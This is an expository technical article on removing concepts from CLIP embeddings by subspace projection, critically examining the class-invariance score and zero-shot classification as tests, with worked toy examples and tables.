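# Class-invariance scores and zero-shot classification as tests of concept removal by subspace projection

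## Embeddings, projections and what it means to remove a concept

Concept removal means editing a neural network's internal representation of an image or a text to remove one property and keep the rest. The property might be the style of a picture, the words written on an object or the gender of the person in a biography. Many methods use a subspace projection, a linear operation that splits the representation into two parts and discards one of them. Applying the projection takes a single matrix multiplication, but testing whether it worked takes much more. *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (Oldfield et al., 2023) applies two tests to CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in a common format. The class-invariance score measures the length of the vectors that represent a given kind of word after a projection. Zero-shot classification checks whether the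 model can still name the object in a picture.

One reason to remove a concept is fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a firm that screens résumés by machine and might want a candidate's gender to have no effect on the outcome. Oldfield and colleagues wanted to stop image generators from imitating the styles of particular artists. In a privacy example from *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), by He, Li and colleagues, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays for one diagnosis and wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) uses removal as a diagnostic. An experimenter deletes a property, such as a word's part of speech, and checks whether the model's predictions change, because the property's presence alone does not prove that the model relies on it. This inference assumes that the deletion removed the property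 and nothing else, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes explicit.

### Embeddings and CLIP

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network assigns to an input. The version of CLIP that Oldfield and colleagues tested, called ViT-B/32, assigns 512 numbers to every image and every text. To compare two embeddings a and b, one usually takes their cosine similarity:

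cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result depends only on the vectors' directions. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained them together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity between each image and its own text, and to lower it between each image and the other texts in the batch. After training, a picture of a goldfish and the phrase "a photo of a goldfish" have similar embeddings.

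This makes it possible to label images without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds the name of every candidate class, and the image encoder embeds the image. The label is the class name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. The class name is usually put inside a short phrase, because a bare word can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has classes for both construction cranes and the birds. The template "A photo of a {label}." raised Radford and colleagues' accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Their best model reached 76.2% in 2021 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The class-name embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the image embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results.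 These weights are not fitted to the images being classified, which matters later, when the image embeddings change and the classifier stays the same.

A single vector has to hold everything the network registers about an input, and the properties interfere with each other. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) opens with a well-known case in which sticking a piece of paper with "iPad" written on it to an apple shifts the network's prediction towards the word. Similarly, Oldfield and colleagues found that an image generator built on CLIP, when given an artist's name, produced both portraits of the artist and pictures in the artist's style.

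### Projecting onto a subspace and onto its complement

A projection starts from a choice of k directions in the embedding space, each of length one and each at right angles to the others. Write them as the columns of a matrix W. For an embedding z, the product Wᵀz is a list of k numbers, the extent of z along each chosen direction, and multiplying by W turns those k numbers back into a vector of the original size. The two steps together form the projection matrix

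P = WWᵀ.

The vector Pz is the part of z that lies in the chosen subspace. The complement projection I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the rest, (I − P)z = z − Pz. The two parts are orthogonal and add up to z, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of z.

Suppose an embedding has three entries. The first stands for the object (2 for a cat, −2 for a dog), the second stands for the style (1 for a painting, −1 for a photograph), and the third is 2 for every input. A painted cat is then z = (2, 1, 2). To pick out style, let W be the single column (0, 1, 0). Then Pz = (0, 1, 0) and (I − P)z = (2, 0, 2), and their squared lengths, 1 and 8, add up to the original 9. Suppose also that the class names "cat" and "dog" have the embeddings (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 2). The projection is applied only to the image embedding.

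| Operation on the painted cat | Result | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 2) | 0.94 | 0 |
| Isolate style | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Delete style | (2, 0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Isolate object | (2, 0, 0) | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Real embeddings only roughly match this toy. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, found that the embeddings of CLIP and two other families of vision models split only partly into a sum of one piece per concept, with the pieces nearly at right angles. There is stronger evidence for the shared entry. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured how far the average embedding lies from zero in ViT-B/32, before any rescaling. The distance was 0.94 times the spread of the embeddings around their average for images,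 and 1.03 times for texts. The toy simplifies here too, because images and texts have different averages.

The last two rows of the table both try to represent a cat without a style, but they give different vectors. Isolating the object keeps only what lies in the object subspace, so it drops the shared part, while deleting the style removes only what lies in the style subspace. The difference is larger in 512 dimensions, where much of an embedding lies in neither subspace. Isolation discards that remainder, which may contain some class information. Deletion keeps it, along with any trace of style that the style subspace missed. Oldfield and colleagues isolated a subspace learned from nouns for classification, and deleted one learned from adjectives to block artists' styles. Good results from one operation are therefore weak evidence about the other.

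A projection nearly always shortens a vector, and cosine similarity then divides by the new length. Rescaling an image embedding doesn't change which class wins, because it multiplies all of that image's scores by the same factor. Rescaling the class-name embeddings can change the winner, because each has lost a different amount of length. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) deleted the direction that best separates images from texts in CLIP and a similar model called SigLIP. Zero-shot accuracy fell by 2.13 points on average after the deletion alone, and by 9.14 points when they also rescaled every vector to length one. Accuracy after projection therefore depends on the rescaling rule as well as the projection.

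The right angles in the definition are also a choice. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that reversibly mixing and stretching an embedding's coordinates loses no information and doesn't change what a linear classifier can predict, but it does change what the same projection recipe deletes. Belrose and colleagues dropped the requirement of right angles in *LEACE* (2023). They found that the smallest edit that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept is in general an oblique projection, which moves points along a slant.

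### Two demands, two measurements

Concept removal should remove the concept from an embedding and preserve the class information, meaning what the embedding encodes about the labels that should be kept. A removal test measures what remains of the concept, and a retention test does the same for the class information.

No single one of these numbers can measure both removal and retention, as the extreme cases show. If the chosen subspace is the whole space, I − P is the zero matrix and maps every embedding to the same point, so removal is perfect but no image can be told from any other. If the subspace contains only the zero vector, I − P changes nothing, so retention is perfect but the concept is untouched. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* makes the same point about a function that outputs random vectors, which erases any concept perfectly but also destroys everything else.

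Materzyńska and colleagues' experiment shows, at less extreme settings, that a projection can do well on one of the two demands and less well on the other. They trained two projections of CLIP embeddings, one to isolate the ability to read written words and one to eliminate it. On ViT-B/32, unmodified CLIP matched pictures of real words to the right text 76.27% of the time. The projection trained to forget spelling cut this to 1.39%, which on its own would suggest near-total success. But it also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 56.72% to 50.37%, so part of what it discarded was about objects. On photographs with a word drawn over them, accuracy rose from 33.04% to 40.62%, because the written words had hurt accuracy more than the projection did. The projection trained to keep spelling raised word matching to 91.89% and lowered accuracy on photographs to 0.19%.

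Even an ideal method must lose some information. Suppose there are eight equally likely embeddings, four of paintings and four of photographs. Knowing which of the eight one has is worth three bits of information, and one of those bits is the style. A bound in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* implies that at most two bits can survive perfect removal. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) aims to reach this limit with an edited embedding that carries no information about the concept and as much as possible about the original. Its theory assumes that the concept and everything worth keeping are unrelated. If they are related, the information worth keeping reveals part of the concept, so no method can keep all of it and also remove the concept completely.

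### Four readings of "removed"

Researchers mean different things when they say a concept has been removed. Most of the literature uses one of four meanings, which range from weak to strong. A small example shows how an embedding can satisfy each weaker meaning but fail the next.

**The concept's embeddings become short.** The projection can leave the vectors that carry the concept with almost no length, but the concept is guaranteed to be gone only if their length is exactly zero. Suppose that all that survives of style is one coordinate, at 0.01 for paintings and −0.01 for photographs. The sign of this coordinate still separates the two styles without error, and a classifier only needs a larger weight to make up for the small scale.

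**No linear classifier finds the concept.** Belrose and colleagues call this linear guardedness, and proved that it holds exactly when the average embedding is the same for every value of the concept. Suppose all photographs sit at 0 on one coordinate, half of the paintings at 1 and the other half at −1. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way ends up making the same guess for every input, but squaring the coordinate separates paintings from photographs completely. A cut-off placed by hand at 0.5 would also catch half of the paintings, because the guarantee concerns the average loss that training minimises, not every threshold one could draw. The weakness matters in practice, as Simai and colleagues note that nonlinear classifiers can readily recover concepts after linear removal.

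**No classifier of any kind finds the concept.** This rules out the squaring trick and all others like it, but much depends on how one scores the classifier. Suppose that 90% of the images are photographs and that every embedding lands on one of two points, half of them on each. At one point all the images are photographs, and at the other 80% are. The best guess at both points is "photograph", which is right 90% of the time, no better than guessing without the embedding. Yet the embedding still carries information about style, since paintings occur at only one of the points.

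**The embedding is statistically independent of the concept.** The embeddings of paintings and of photographs then have the same distribution, so seeing an embedding does not change the odds of either style. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain independence as the case in which no function of the embedding, from a rich enough class, correlates with any function of the concept. This is close to requiring that every classifier fail, and the two requirements are the same if we score classifiers on the probabilities they assign instead of on their best guesses.

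However, nobody can run every classifier, so an experiment can only show that the ones tried failed. Jin and colleagues treat such a failure as evidence about the stated procedure, not as proof of independence. A different classifier, or the same one with more training data, might still succeed.

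## How the subspaces under test are learned

Both tests depend on the matrix W, whose columns span the subspace. Oldfield and colleagues wanted to learn one subspace for what an image or text is about and another for how it looks, using parts of speech instead of labelled pictures. Nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance, and CLIP's training gives a caption and its picture similar embeddings. A direction along which nouns vary and adjectives do not might therefore also track the objects in photographs. The learning step uses no images, so the transfer from words to images is an assumption, and zero-shot classification is one way to check it.

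### The objective and its solution

The words came from WordNet, a database of English that sorts words by part of speech. Oldfield and colleagues dropped every word listed under two or more parts of speech, such as "orange", which is both a fruit and a colour. That left 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs. CLIP's text encoder embedded each word, and the embeddings of word class i form the columns of a matrix Xᵢ.

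The aim is to choose the k directions in W so that the words of one class extend far along them and all other words extend very little. The sum of the squared entries of WᵀXᵢ, written ‖WᵀXᵢ‖², is the total squared length of the class's words inside the subspace. The objective is to choose W to maximise

(1 − λ)‖WᵀXᵢ‖² − λ Σⱼ ‖WᵀXⱼ‖², subject to WᵀW = I,

where j runs over the other three word classes and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The condition WᵀW = I fixes the length of the columns. Without it, one could raise a positive score without limit just by making W longer.

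Solving this takes no gradual training. The trace of a square matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and ‖WᵀX‖² equals tr(WᵀXXᵀW). Every term then has the same shape, so the terms combine into one:

tr(WᵀCᵢW), with Cᵢ = (1 − λ)XᵢXᵢᵀ − λ Σⱼ XⱼXⱼᵀ.

The matrix Cᵢ depends only on the words and on λ. For a single direction w of length one, the objective equals wᵀCᵢw, which we call the direction's score. An eigenvector of Cᵢ is a direction that the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor, its eigenvalue, equals the direction's score. By a standard theorem, the k directions that together maximize the objective are the eigenvectors with the k largest eigenvalues. Oldfield and colleagues spent almost 29 minutes embedding the words and then 1.1 seconds computing the subspaces for all four word classes.

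The formula above sums over words, and WordNet has nearly four times as many nouns as other words combined. Dividing each class's term by its number of words corrects for this imbalance, and the solution is still a set of leading eigenvectors.

### What λ controls

Suppose the embedding has just three directions, the words' coordinates along them are uncorrelated, and we know the average squared coordinate along each. The table gives invented values and the resulting scores for the noun subspace.

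| Direction | Nouns | Other three classes, summed | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.5 | −8 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

With k = 1, the method picks A at λ = 0, B at λ = 0.5 and C at λ = 1. At λ = 0 it uses only the nouns and, for zero-mean data, reduces to principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which they vary most. The other words may vary just as much in those directions, as they do along A. At λ = 1 it uses only the other classes and finds the directions in which they vary least, but the nouns may hardly vary there either.

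Oldfield and colleagues saw the same pattern in real embeddings when they plotted the first two coordinates of words from each class. At λ = 0 the classes overlapped, and at λ = 1 almost every word landed near zero. They used λ = 0.5 in all their main experiments. They also compared values of λ using the class-invariance score, but this is weak support for 0.5 because they used the same score to evaluate the finished subspaces.

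The balance at λ = 0.5 also depends on the number of word classes, because each extra class adds its own penalty. With four classes, a direction scores above zero only if the target class's mean squared projection onto it exceeds the sum of the other three classes' mean squared projections. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), an older method for two groups of data, has a similar parameter, α, that weights the background group's variance. Dividing Oldfield and colleagues' objective by 1 − λ shows that α corresponds to λ/(1 − λ), so λ = 0.5 is equivalent to α = 1. Each α gives a different trade-off, and α = 1 has no special status.

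Fisher discriminant analysis and the Fukunaga–Koontz transform are classical methods that look similar but have different aims. Fisher discriminant analysis finds directions that separate the class averages while keeping each class tightly bunched, and with four classes it gives at most three directions. The Fukunaga–Koontz transform finds directions where one class is large and another small, but it handles only two classes and needs two eigenvector computations instead of one.

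### Working on the sphere

Cosine similarity ignores length, so rescaling every CLIP embedding to length one doesn't change any comparison. The embeddings then lie on a sphere in 512 dimensions. An ordinary projection generally moves a point off that sphere, so Oldfield and colleagues preferred to approximate the sphere near the data with a flat space, project there, and map the result back to the sphere.

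The flat space touches the sphere at one point, the mean μ, and is called the tangent space at μ. The mean here is the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the data, measured along the surface. The logarithmic map carries an embedding z to the tangent space. It finds the angle θ between z and μ, subtracts from z the part that lies along μ, and rescales what is left to length θ:

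Log(z) = θ · (z − (μ·z)μ) / ‖z − (μ·z)μ‖, with θ = arccos(μ·z).

A vector's length in the tangent space is therefore its angle from the mean, as the derivation in *AREA* (2026) spells out for CLIP. The exponential map reverses the step. It starts at μ and travels along the sphere in the direction of a tangent vector t, for a distance equal to t's length:

Exp(t) = cos(‖t‖) μ + sin(‖t‖) t/‖t‖.

Oldfield and colleagues learned the subspace by solving the same eigenvector problem with Log(x) in place of each word embedding x. They then computed Exp(WWᵀ Log(z)) to isolate a property and Exp((I − WWᵀ) Log(z)) to delete it.

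For example, let μ = (0, 0, 1) and z = (0.48, 0.36, 0.8), with the object in the first entry and the style in the second. The angle between them is 0.64 radians. The logarithmic map at μ takes z to (0.51, 0.39, 0). Deleting the style leaves (0.51, 0, 0), and the exponential map turns this into (0.49, 0, 0.87), which has length one. Deleting the style directly from z would give (0.48, 0, 0.8), which has length 0.93.

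The flat and spherical methods differ more when isolating a property. Isolating the object with the flat method gives (0.48, 0, 0), without the shared third entry. Isolating it on the sphere again gives (0.49, 0, 0.87), because the exponential map starts from the mean and so restores the shared part. On the sphere, an embedding with no component in the chosen subspace ends up at μ instead of at zero, so its cosine similarity to a class name is still defined.

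*Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logarithmic and exponential maps to several kinds of embedding space. In its formulas for flat space, the logarithmic map subtracts the mean and the exponential map adds it back. Oldfield and colleagues found that the spherical version gave higher zero-shot accuracy than flat subspaces on almost all of 15 datasets. But their formula for the flat projection doesn't subtract the mean, which Levi and Gilboa found is far from zero, so the difference in accuracy may reflect the mean as much as the curvature.

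The choice of mean also matters because the flat approximation is accurate only near the point where it touches the sphere. Statisticians therefore place that point at the mean, as *Multivariate Planar Curves* (2025) explains for a related problem. Oldfield and colleagues' formula has a single μ for images and texts, but Levi and Gilboa could separate the two perfectly in one standard collection using only two of CLIP's 512 entries, so a mean taken over words would be some distance from the images to which the projection is later applied.

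### Choosing k

One eigenvector computation yields every direction in order of score, so trying another k costs almost nothing. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no rule for choosing it, and their own values vary widely:

| Use | Size of the embedding | k |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating nouns for zero-shot classification | 512 | 500 |
| Deleting nouns or adjectives for most generated images | 1,024 | 768 |
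| Deleting nouns from artists' names | 1,024 | 32 |
| Deleting artists' styles with a separate subspace | 1,024 | 512 |
| Deleting gore with a separate subspace | 1,024 | 128 |

The noun projection for classification discards only 12 of 512 directions, a much milder edit than the phrase "noun subspace" suggests. In image generation, raising k gradually removed more of the snow or more of London from the pictures.

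At k = 768, the noun and adjective subspaces must share at least 512 dimensions, because the whole space has only 1,024. Yet at λ = 0.5 no direction can score above zero for both nouns and adjectives, because each class would have to extend further along it than the other. At least 512 of the 1,536 eigenvectors in the two subspaces therefore have scores of zero or below. These eigenvectors are included only because k is large, and along each of them the other word classes together extend at least as far as the class the subspace is named for.

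Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, give a rule for choosing the number of directions in a related method. They asked a language model for words about a criterion such as colour, embedded them with CLIP and ranked the resulting directions by their share of the words' total squared length. The top directions were the best at telling colours apart, and directions further down the ranking were worse at colour and better at shape. The rule is to plot the running total of the shares and keep the directions up to the point where the curve bends most sharply. Subspaces for different criteria still overlapped more than random subspaces of the same size would. Wang and colleagues rank directions by one word list alone, as λ = 0 does, so the rule would need adapting before it could set k for Oldfield and colleagues' objective.

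### Subspaces for narrower themes

Deleting the adjective subspace stopped an image generator from imitating artists, but it also removed ordinary descriptions such as "stormy" and "red". Oldfield and colleagues therefore learned subspaces for single themes. They asked ChatGPT for 250 famous painters and visual artists, then asked twice more for further names. Adding surnames as separate entries gave 830 phrases. The same procedure produced 371 phrases about gore. Each list replaced the target class in the objective, and all four parts of speech were the classes to avoid. A list of n phrases can span at most n dimensions, so a short list limits k.

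The opposing classes made a visible difference. When Oldfield and colleagues set λ = 0 and deleted the gore subspace, the generator could no longer draw cranberry juice properly. At λ = 0.5 it could, and the gore was still removed. Deleting the artist subspace also blocked the style of Qi Baishi, a painter who was not on the list. This suggests that the subspace captures something about artists in general, although it is only one example.

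More systematic evidence on themes is less encouraging. Park, Lee and Shim (2026), in *Keep It CALM*, built subspaces from 30 words for each of seven unsafe categories, including violence and self-harm. Subspaces learned from two separate small samples of words in the same category were at large angles to each other, and the angles shrank as the samples grew. A subspace learned from six categories covered the seventh much less well than the six it was learned from. Adding dimensions did not close the gap, and it disturbed harmless neighbouring topics such as medical emergencies and combat sports. These subspaces came from the unsafe words alone, with no opposing classes, and from much shorter lists than Oldfield and colleagues used. Both differences probably make the results look worse than they would for the gore subspace, but a handful of generated pictures is not enough to tell by how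 much.

Oldfield and colleagues also admit that grammar can't separate two meanings of a word within one part of speech. Both meanings of "crane" are nouns, for example, so both stay in the noun subspace. For these cases they again tried a theme subspace, this one learned from 2,758 animal names. Isolating it made "a photo of a crane" produce pictures of the bird, and deleting it made "A photo of a bass" produce only guitars. This remedy requires knowing in advance which ambiguity matters and writing a word list for it.

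## The class-invariance score

Embeddings of nouns should have long projections onto a subspace learned from nouns, and those of other words should have short ones. Oldfield and colleagues check this with their class invariance metric. "Class" here means a part of speech, not an object class as in zero-shot classification.

### Definition

For subspace i and word class j, the class-invariance score is

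sᵢⱼ = (1/nⱼ) ‖WᵢᵀYⱼ‖².

The columns of Yⱼ are the tangent vectors at μ of nⱼ words from class j, so the score is the average squared length of their projections onto the subspace. If k = 2 and the class has two words, with projections (0.3, 0.4) and (0.1, 0), the squared lengths are 0.25 and 0.01 and the score is 0.13.

Because the score is an average, it can hide exceptions. A class scores 0.01 if every word has length 0.1, but also if one word in a hundred has length 1 and the rest have length 0. Anyone using the score as a removal test should also report the largest value.

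Oldfield and colleagues' poster describes the score as measuring the "presence" of one part of speech in another's subspace. Presence in this sense is the average squared length of a group of vectors, which equals their spread around their average plus the squared length of that average. If half the words sit at 0.5 on one coordinate and half at −0.5, they score 0.25. Words that all sit at 0.5 also score 0.25, even though the coordinate doesn't distinguish them from one another.

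With four word classes there are four subspaces, so the scores fill a four-by-four table with a row for each subspace and a column for each class. The diagonal holds each class's score in its own subspace.

### Reading the table for isolation and deletion

The same table has to be read differently depending on what one does with the subspace:

| Operation | Diagonal entry | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
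| Isolate the subspace | Retention: how much of the wanted class survives (should be high) | Leakage: how much of the other classes survives (should be low) |
| Delete the subspace | Removal: how much of the unwanted class goes (should be high) | Collateral loss: how much of the other classes goes with it (should be low) |

We can keep what a phrase is about and remove how it looks by either isolating the noun subspace or deleting the adjective subspace. If we isolate the noun subspace, the test of removal is the adjectives' entry in the noun row. If we delete the adjective subspace, the relevant entries are all in the adjective row. The adjectives' entry in that row is the squared length that the deletion removes. The squared length that remains is the adjectives' total minus that entry, but the table does not include the total.

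The scores also depend on k. Adding a direction to a subspace can only add squared length, so every entry rises or stays level as k grows. When the subspace covers the whole tangent space, each entry equals the class's total, and all four rows are identical. Scores computed at one k therefore give little information about a much larger subspace with the same name.

### What Oldfield and colleagues found

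The main comparison used ViT-B/32 and 5,000 words from each part of speech except adverbs, of which only 3,910 had passed the filter. Oldfield and colleagues scored three sets of subspaces, all computed in the tangent space. The first came from principal geodesic analysis, the spherical version of PCA, applied to the target class alone. The second minimised the length of the other three classes and ignored the target. The third was their own, with λ = 0.5. They wanted diagonal entries near 1 and off-diagonal entries near 0, and reported that their subspaces came closer to this than either baseline.

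They then repeated the measurement with k = 64 for six values of λ and two sizes of CLIP. This time they divided the four entries in each row by their sum. The table gives the diagonal entries, with ViT-B/32 before the slash and the larger ViT-L/14 after it.

| λ | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.28 / 0.30 | 0.21 / 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.30 |
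| 0.25 | 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.39 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.29 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.83 | 0.58 / 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.15 / 0.17 |

Oldfield and colleagues concluded that λ = 0.5 is a sensible choice for both models. The table supports that for ViT-B/32, where raising λ to 0.75 nearly halves the adjectives' share of their own subspace and makes nouns the largest class in it, at 0.39. On ViT-L/14, however, 0.75 gives a higher share than 0.5 for all four parts of speech.

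The shares can't settle the matter because dividing by the row sum discards the lengths. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give the same shares as scores of 0.004 and 0.001, so a subspace at high λ may look clean only because words of every class have almost no component in it. Something like this probably happened at λ = 1 on ViT-B/32, where the adjective, verb and adverb subspaces have nearly the same shares, with a noun share of 0.41 or 0.42 in each. Most likely, all three subspaces consist largely of the same directions, and every word has only a small component along them.

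The off-diagonal entries favour isolation over deletion. At λ = 0.5 on ViT-B/32, the adjective subspace holds 0.52 of an average adjective's squared length and 0.24 of an average noun's, so deleting it takes nearly half as much from nouns as from adjectives. Isolating the noun subspace keeps 0.74 of an average noun's squared length and only 0.13 of an average adjective's. On ViT-L/14, deleting the adjective subspace removes less from nouns (0.18) and more from adjectives (0.60).

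All of these figures are for 64 directions. The noun subspace used for classification had 500 of the 512 directions, so it must retain far more of the other parts of speech.

Oldfield and colleagues also scored subspaces for three themes: artists' styles, nudity and gore. For each, they compared 200 random WordNet words with 200 words from the theme's list, again with k = 64 and λ = 0.5. The theme words scored much higher than the random words for all three themes. The charts' scales run to 0.8 for artists, 0.6 for nudity and 0.4 for gore, so the theme words' scores are probably about that high. The subspaces they deleted to change generated images were larger, so this test did not cover them either.

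### The ceiling on the score

The highest possible score is different for each group of words and is generally not 1, so those three numbers don't mean that the artist subspace does twice as well as the gore subspace.

A word's squared length in the subspace can't exceed its squared length in the whole tangent space, which is θ², where θ is the word's angle from μ in radians. Averaging over the class gives

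sᵢⱼ ≤ (1/nⱼ) Σ θ²,

where the sum runs over the words of class j. The ceiling is the mean squared angle to μ. Reaching 1 would take words that lie, in the root-mean-square sense, at least 1 radian (57°) from the mean.

A maximum of 1 is correct for flat subspaces, because a CLIP embedding rescaled to length one has a squared length of 1 before projection. The poster uses this form of the score, with the embeddings themselves in place of their tangent vectors, and the target may have come from there.

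One can estimate the ceiling from the average cosine similarity c between two embeddings of the same kind, which researchers often publish. For a large collection, the average of the embeddings has length √c, which is also the average cosine between an embedding and the direction of that average. The true mean on the sphere differs slightly from that direction, but *AREA* treats the two as interchangeable when the embeddings lie close together. The ceiling is then roughly arccos(√c)², and somewhat more if the angles vary a lot.

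| Average cosine between two words | Average cosine with the mean | Angle to the mean | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Close to 0 | 90° | 2.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 57° | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 33° | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.10 |

*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) measured an average of about 0.3 within each kind of input for MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. That would put the ceiling almost exactly at 1. But MSCOCO's captions are whole sentences, and short labels may be closer together. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) found that in both CLIP and another model, BLIP, text embeddings of class names cluster tightly while image embeddings spread out. If single words behave like class names, their ceiling is below 1.

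The score's ceiling also changes with the model. Trained text encoders place their embeddings in a narrow cone, as *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains, and the typical cosine between unrelated texts depends on the encoder. A score of 0.3 could be close to the ceiling in one model and a third of it in another.

The choice of μ also matters. Computing it from words and images together would move it away from the words and raise their ceiling, even though the words had not changed.

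### The retained fraction

The repair is to divide the score by its ceiling. We call the result the retained fraction:

rᵢⱼ = ‖WᵢᵀYⱼ‖² / ‖Yⱼ‖².

The class-invariance score rᵢⱼ is the share of the class vector's squared length that lies in the subspace, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Deleting the subspace leaves a share of 1 − rᵢⱼ. Statisticians use the same idea to measure how much variation a fitted model accounts for. *Principal Geodesic Analysis applied to climate time series* (2023), for example, uses "unexplained variance" for the summed squared distance between the data points and their projections.

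The invented numbers below show what difference the division makes. Suppose nouns have an average squared length of 0.60 before projection and adjectives 0.30.

| Subspace | Words | Score | Share of row | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | Nouns | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Noun | Adjectives | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Adjective | Nouns | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Adjective | Adjectives | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

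The noun and adjective subspaces have the same retained fractions, but noun vectors are longer before projection. This makes the noun subspace appear to retain its own words twice as well by raw score, and to be much cleaner by row share (0.86 against 0.60).

A difference of this kind probably affects the real tables. At λ = 0 on ViT-B/32, the adverb subspace is the one that best fits the adverbs, yet adverbs have the smallest share of its row, 0.21 against 0.28 for nouns. This would be strange if all four classes had the same total length, but it is easier to explain if adverbs lie closer to μ than the other words do.

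The row shares don't give the retained fractions because the totals are missing, but the totals cancel in a ratio of ratios. At λ = 0.5 on ViT-B/32, the average noun's squared length is 5.7 times the average adjective's in the noun subspace and 0.46 times in the adjective subspace. Dividing 5.7 by 0.46 gives about 12, compared with 1.6 at λ = 0. The result would be 1 if the two subspaces kept nouns and adjectives in the same proportion. On ViT-L/14 it rises from 1.9 at λ = 0 to 19 at λ = 0.5 and 52 at λ = 0.75. So the two subspaces differ in which words they retain, and the difference is not a by-product of nouns having longer vectors.

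### The score and the training objective

With each class's term divided by its number of words, the training objective is

(1 − λ)sᵢᵢ − λ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ,

where j runs over the other three classes. This is a weighted difference between the diagonal entry of row i and its off-diagonal entries. At λ = 0.5 the weights are equal, so the method searches for the subspace whose diagonal entry exceeds the sum of the others by as much as possible. The evaluation then asks whether the diagonal entries are large and the others small.

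Both baselines use the same objective, with λ at its extreme values of 0 and 1. On the words used for fitting, no subspace of the same size can have a larger diagonal entry than the one learned at λ = 0, or a smaller off-diagonal sum than the one learned at λ = 1. Likewise, none can beat λ = 0.5 on the difference between the two, so the winner by that measure could be known without running the experiment.

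If all four parts of speech had the same spread in every direction, each share would be 0.25 at any λ, so the noun subspace's 0.74 on ViT-B/32 is evidence that CLIP's text encoder embeds nouns differently from other words. The score does not show whether this difference has to do with objects. The difference could partly reflect how rare the words are, or how many of them are names.

The scored words also overlap with the words used for fitting. Oldfield and colleagues took the 200 words for each theme from the same list they used to fit its subspace. For parts of speech, the word counts they give for fitting include every word that passed the filter, so none were left for a separate test. The random WordNet words in the theme test have the same problem, since all four parts of speech served as the classes to avoid.

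How much this matters depends on the number of words for each of the 512 dimensions. With about 219 nouns per dimension, the subspace can hardly adapt to individual nouns, and new ones would probably score much the same. There were fewer than eight adverbs per dimension, so the adverb scores may be somewhat too high. The gore list had 371 phrases, which is less than one per dimension. If those phrases pointed in random directions, the 64 directions that fit them best would still hold about 43% of their squared length, by a standard calculation for random matrices, but only 12.5% (64/512) of the squared length of new random phrases. The fitted phrases could therefore score high without sharing a theme.

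Park and colleagues found that small samples of words from one unsafe category give quite different subspaces, which suggests that this problem also arises in practice. An easy remedy is to fit on half of each list and score the other half.

### Length and information

Held-out words and a proper ceiling would make the score a better measure of length, but concept removal is not about length. The earlier example of a surviving coordinate at 0.01 for paintings and −0.01 for photographs still works when the values are noisy. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, and a second coordinate has the same distribution for both styles, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

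| Coordinate | Paintings | Photographs | Average squared length | Accuracy of the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.01 ± 0.001 | −0.01 ± 0.001 | 0.0001 | Practically 100% |
| Long | 0 ± 0.5 | 0 ± 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |

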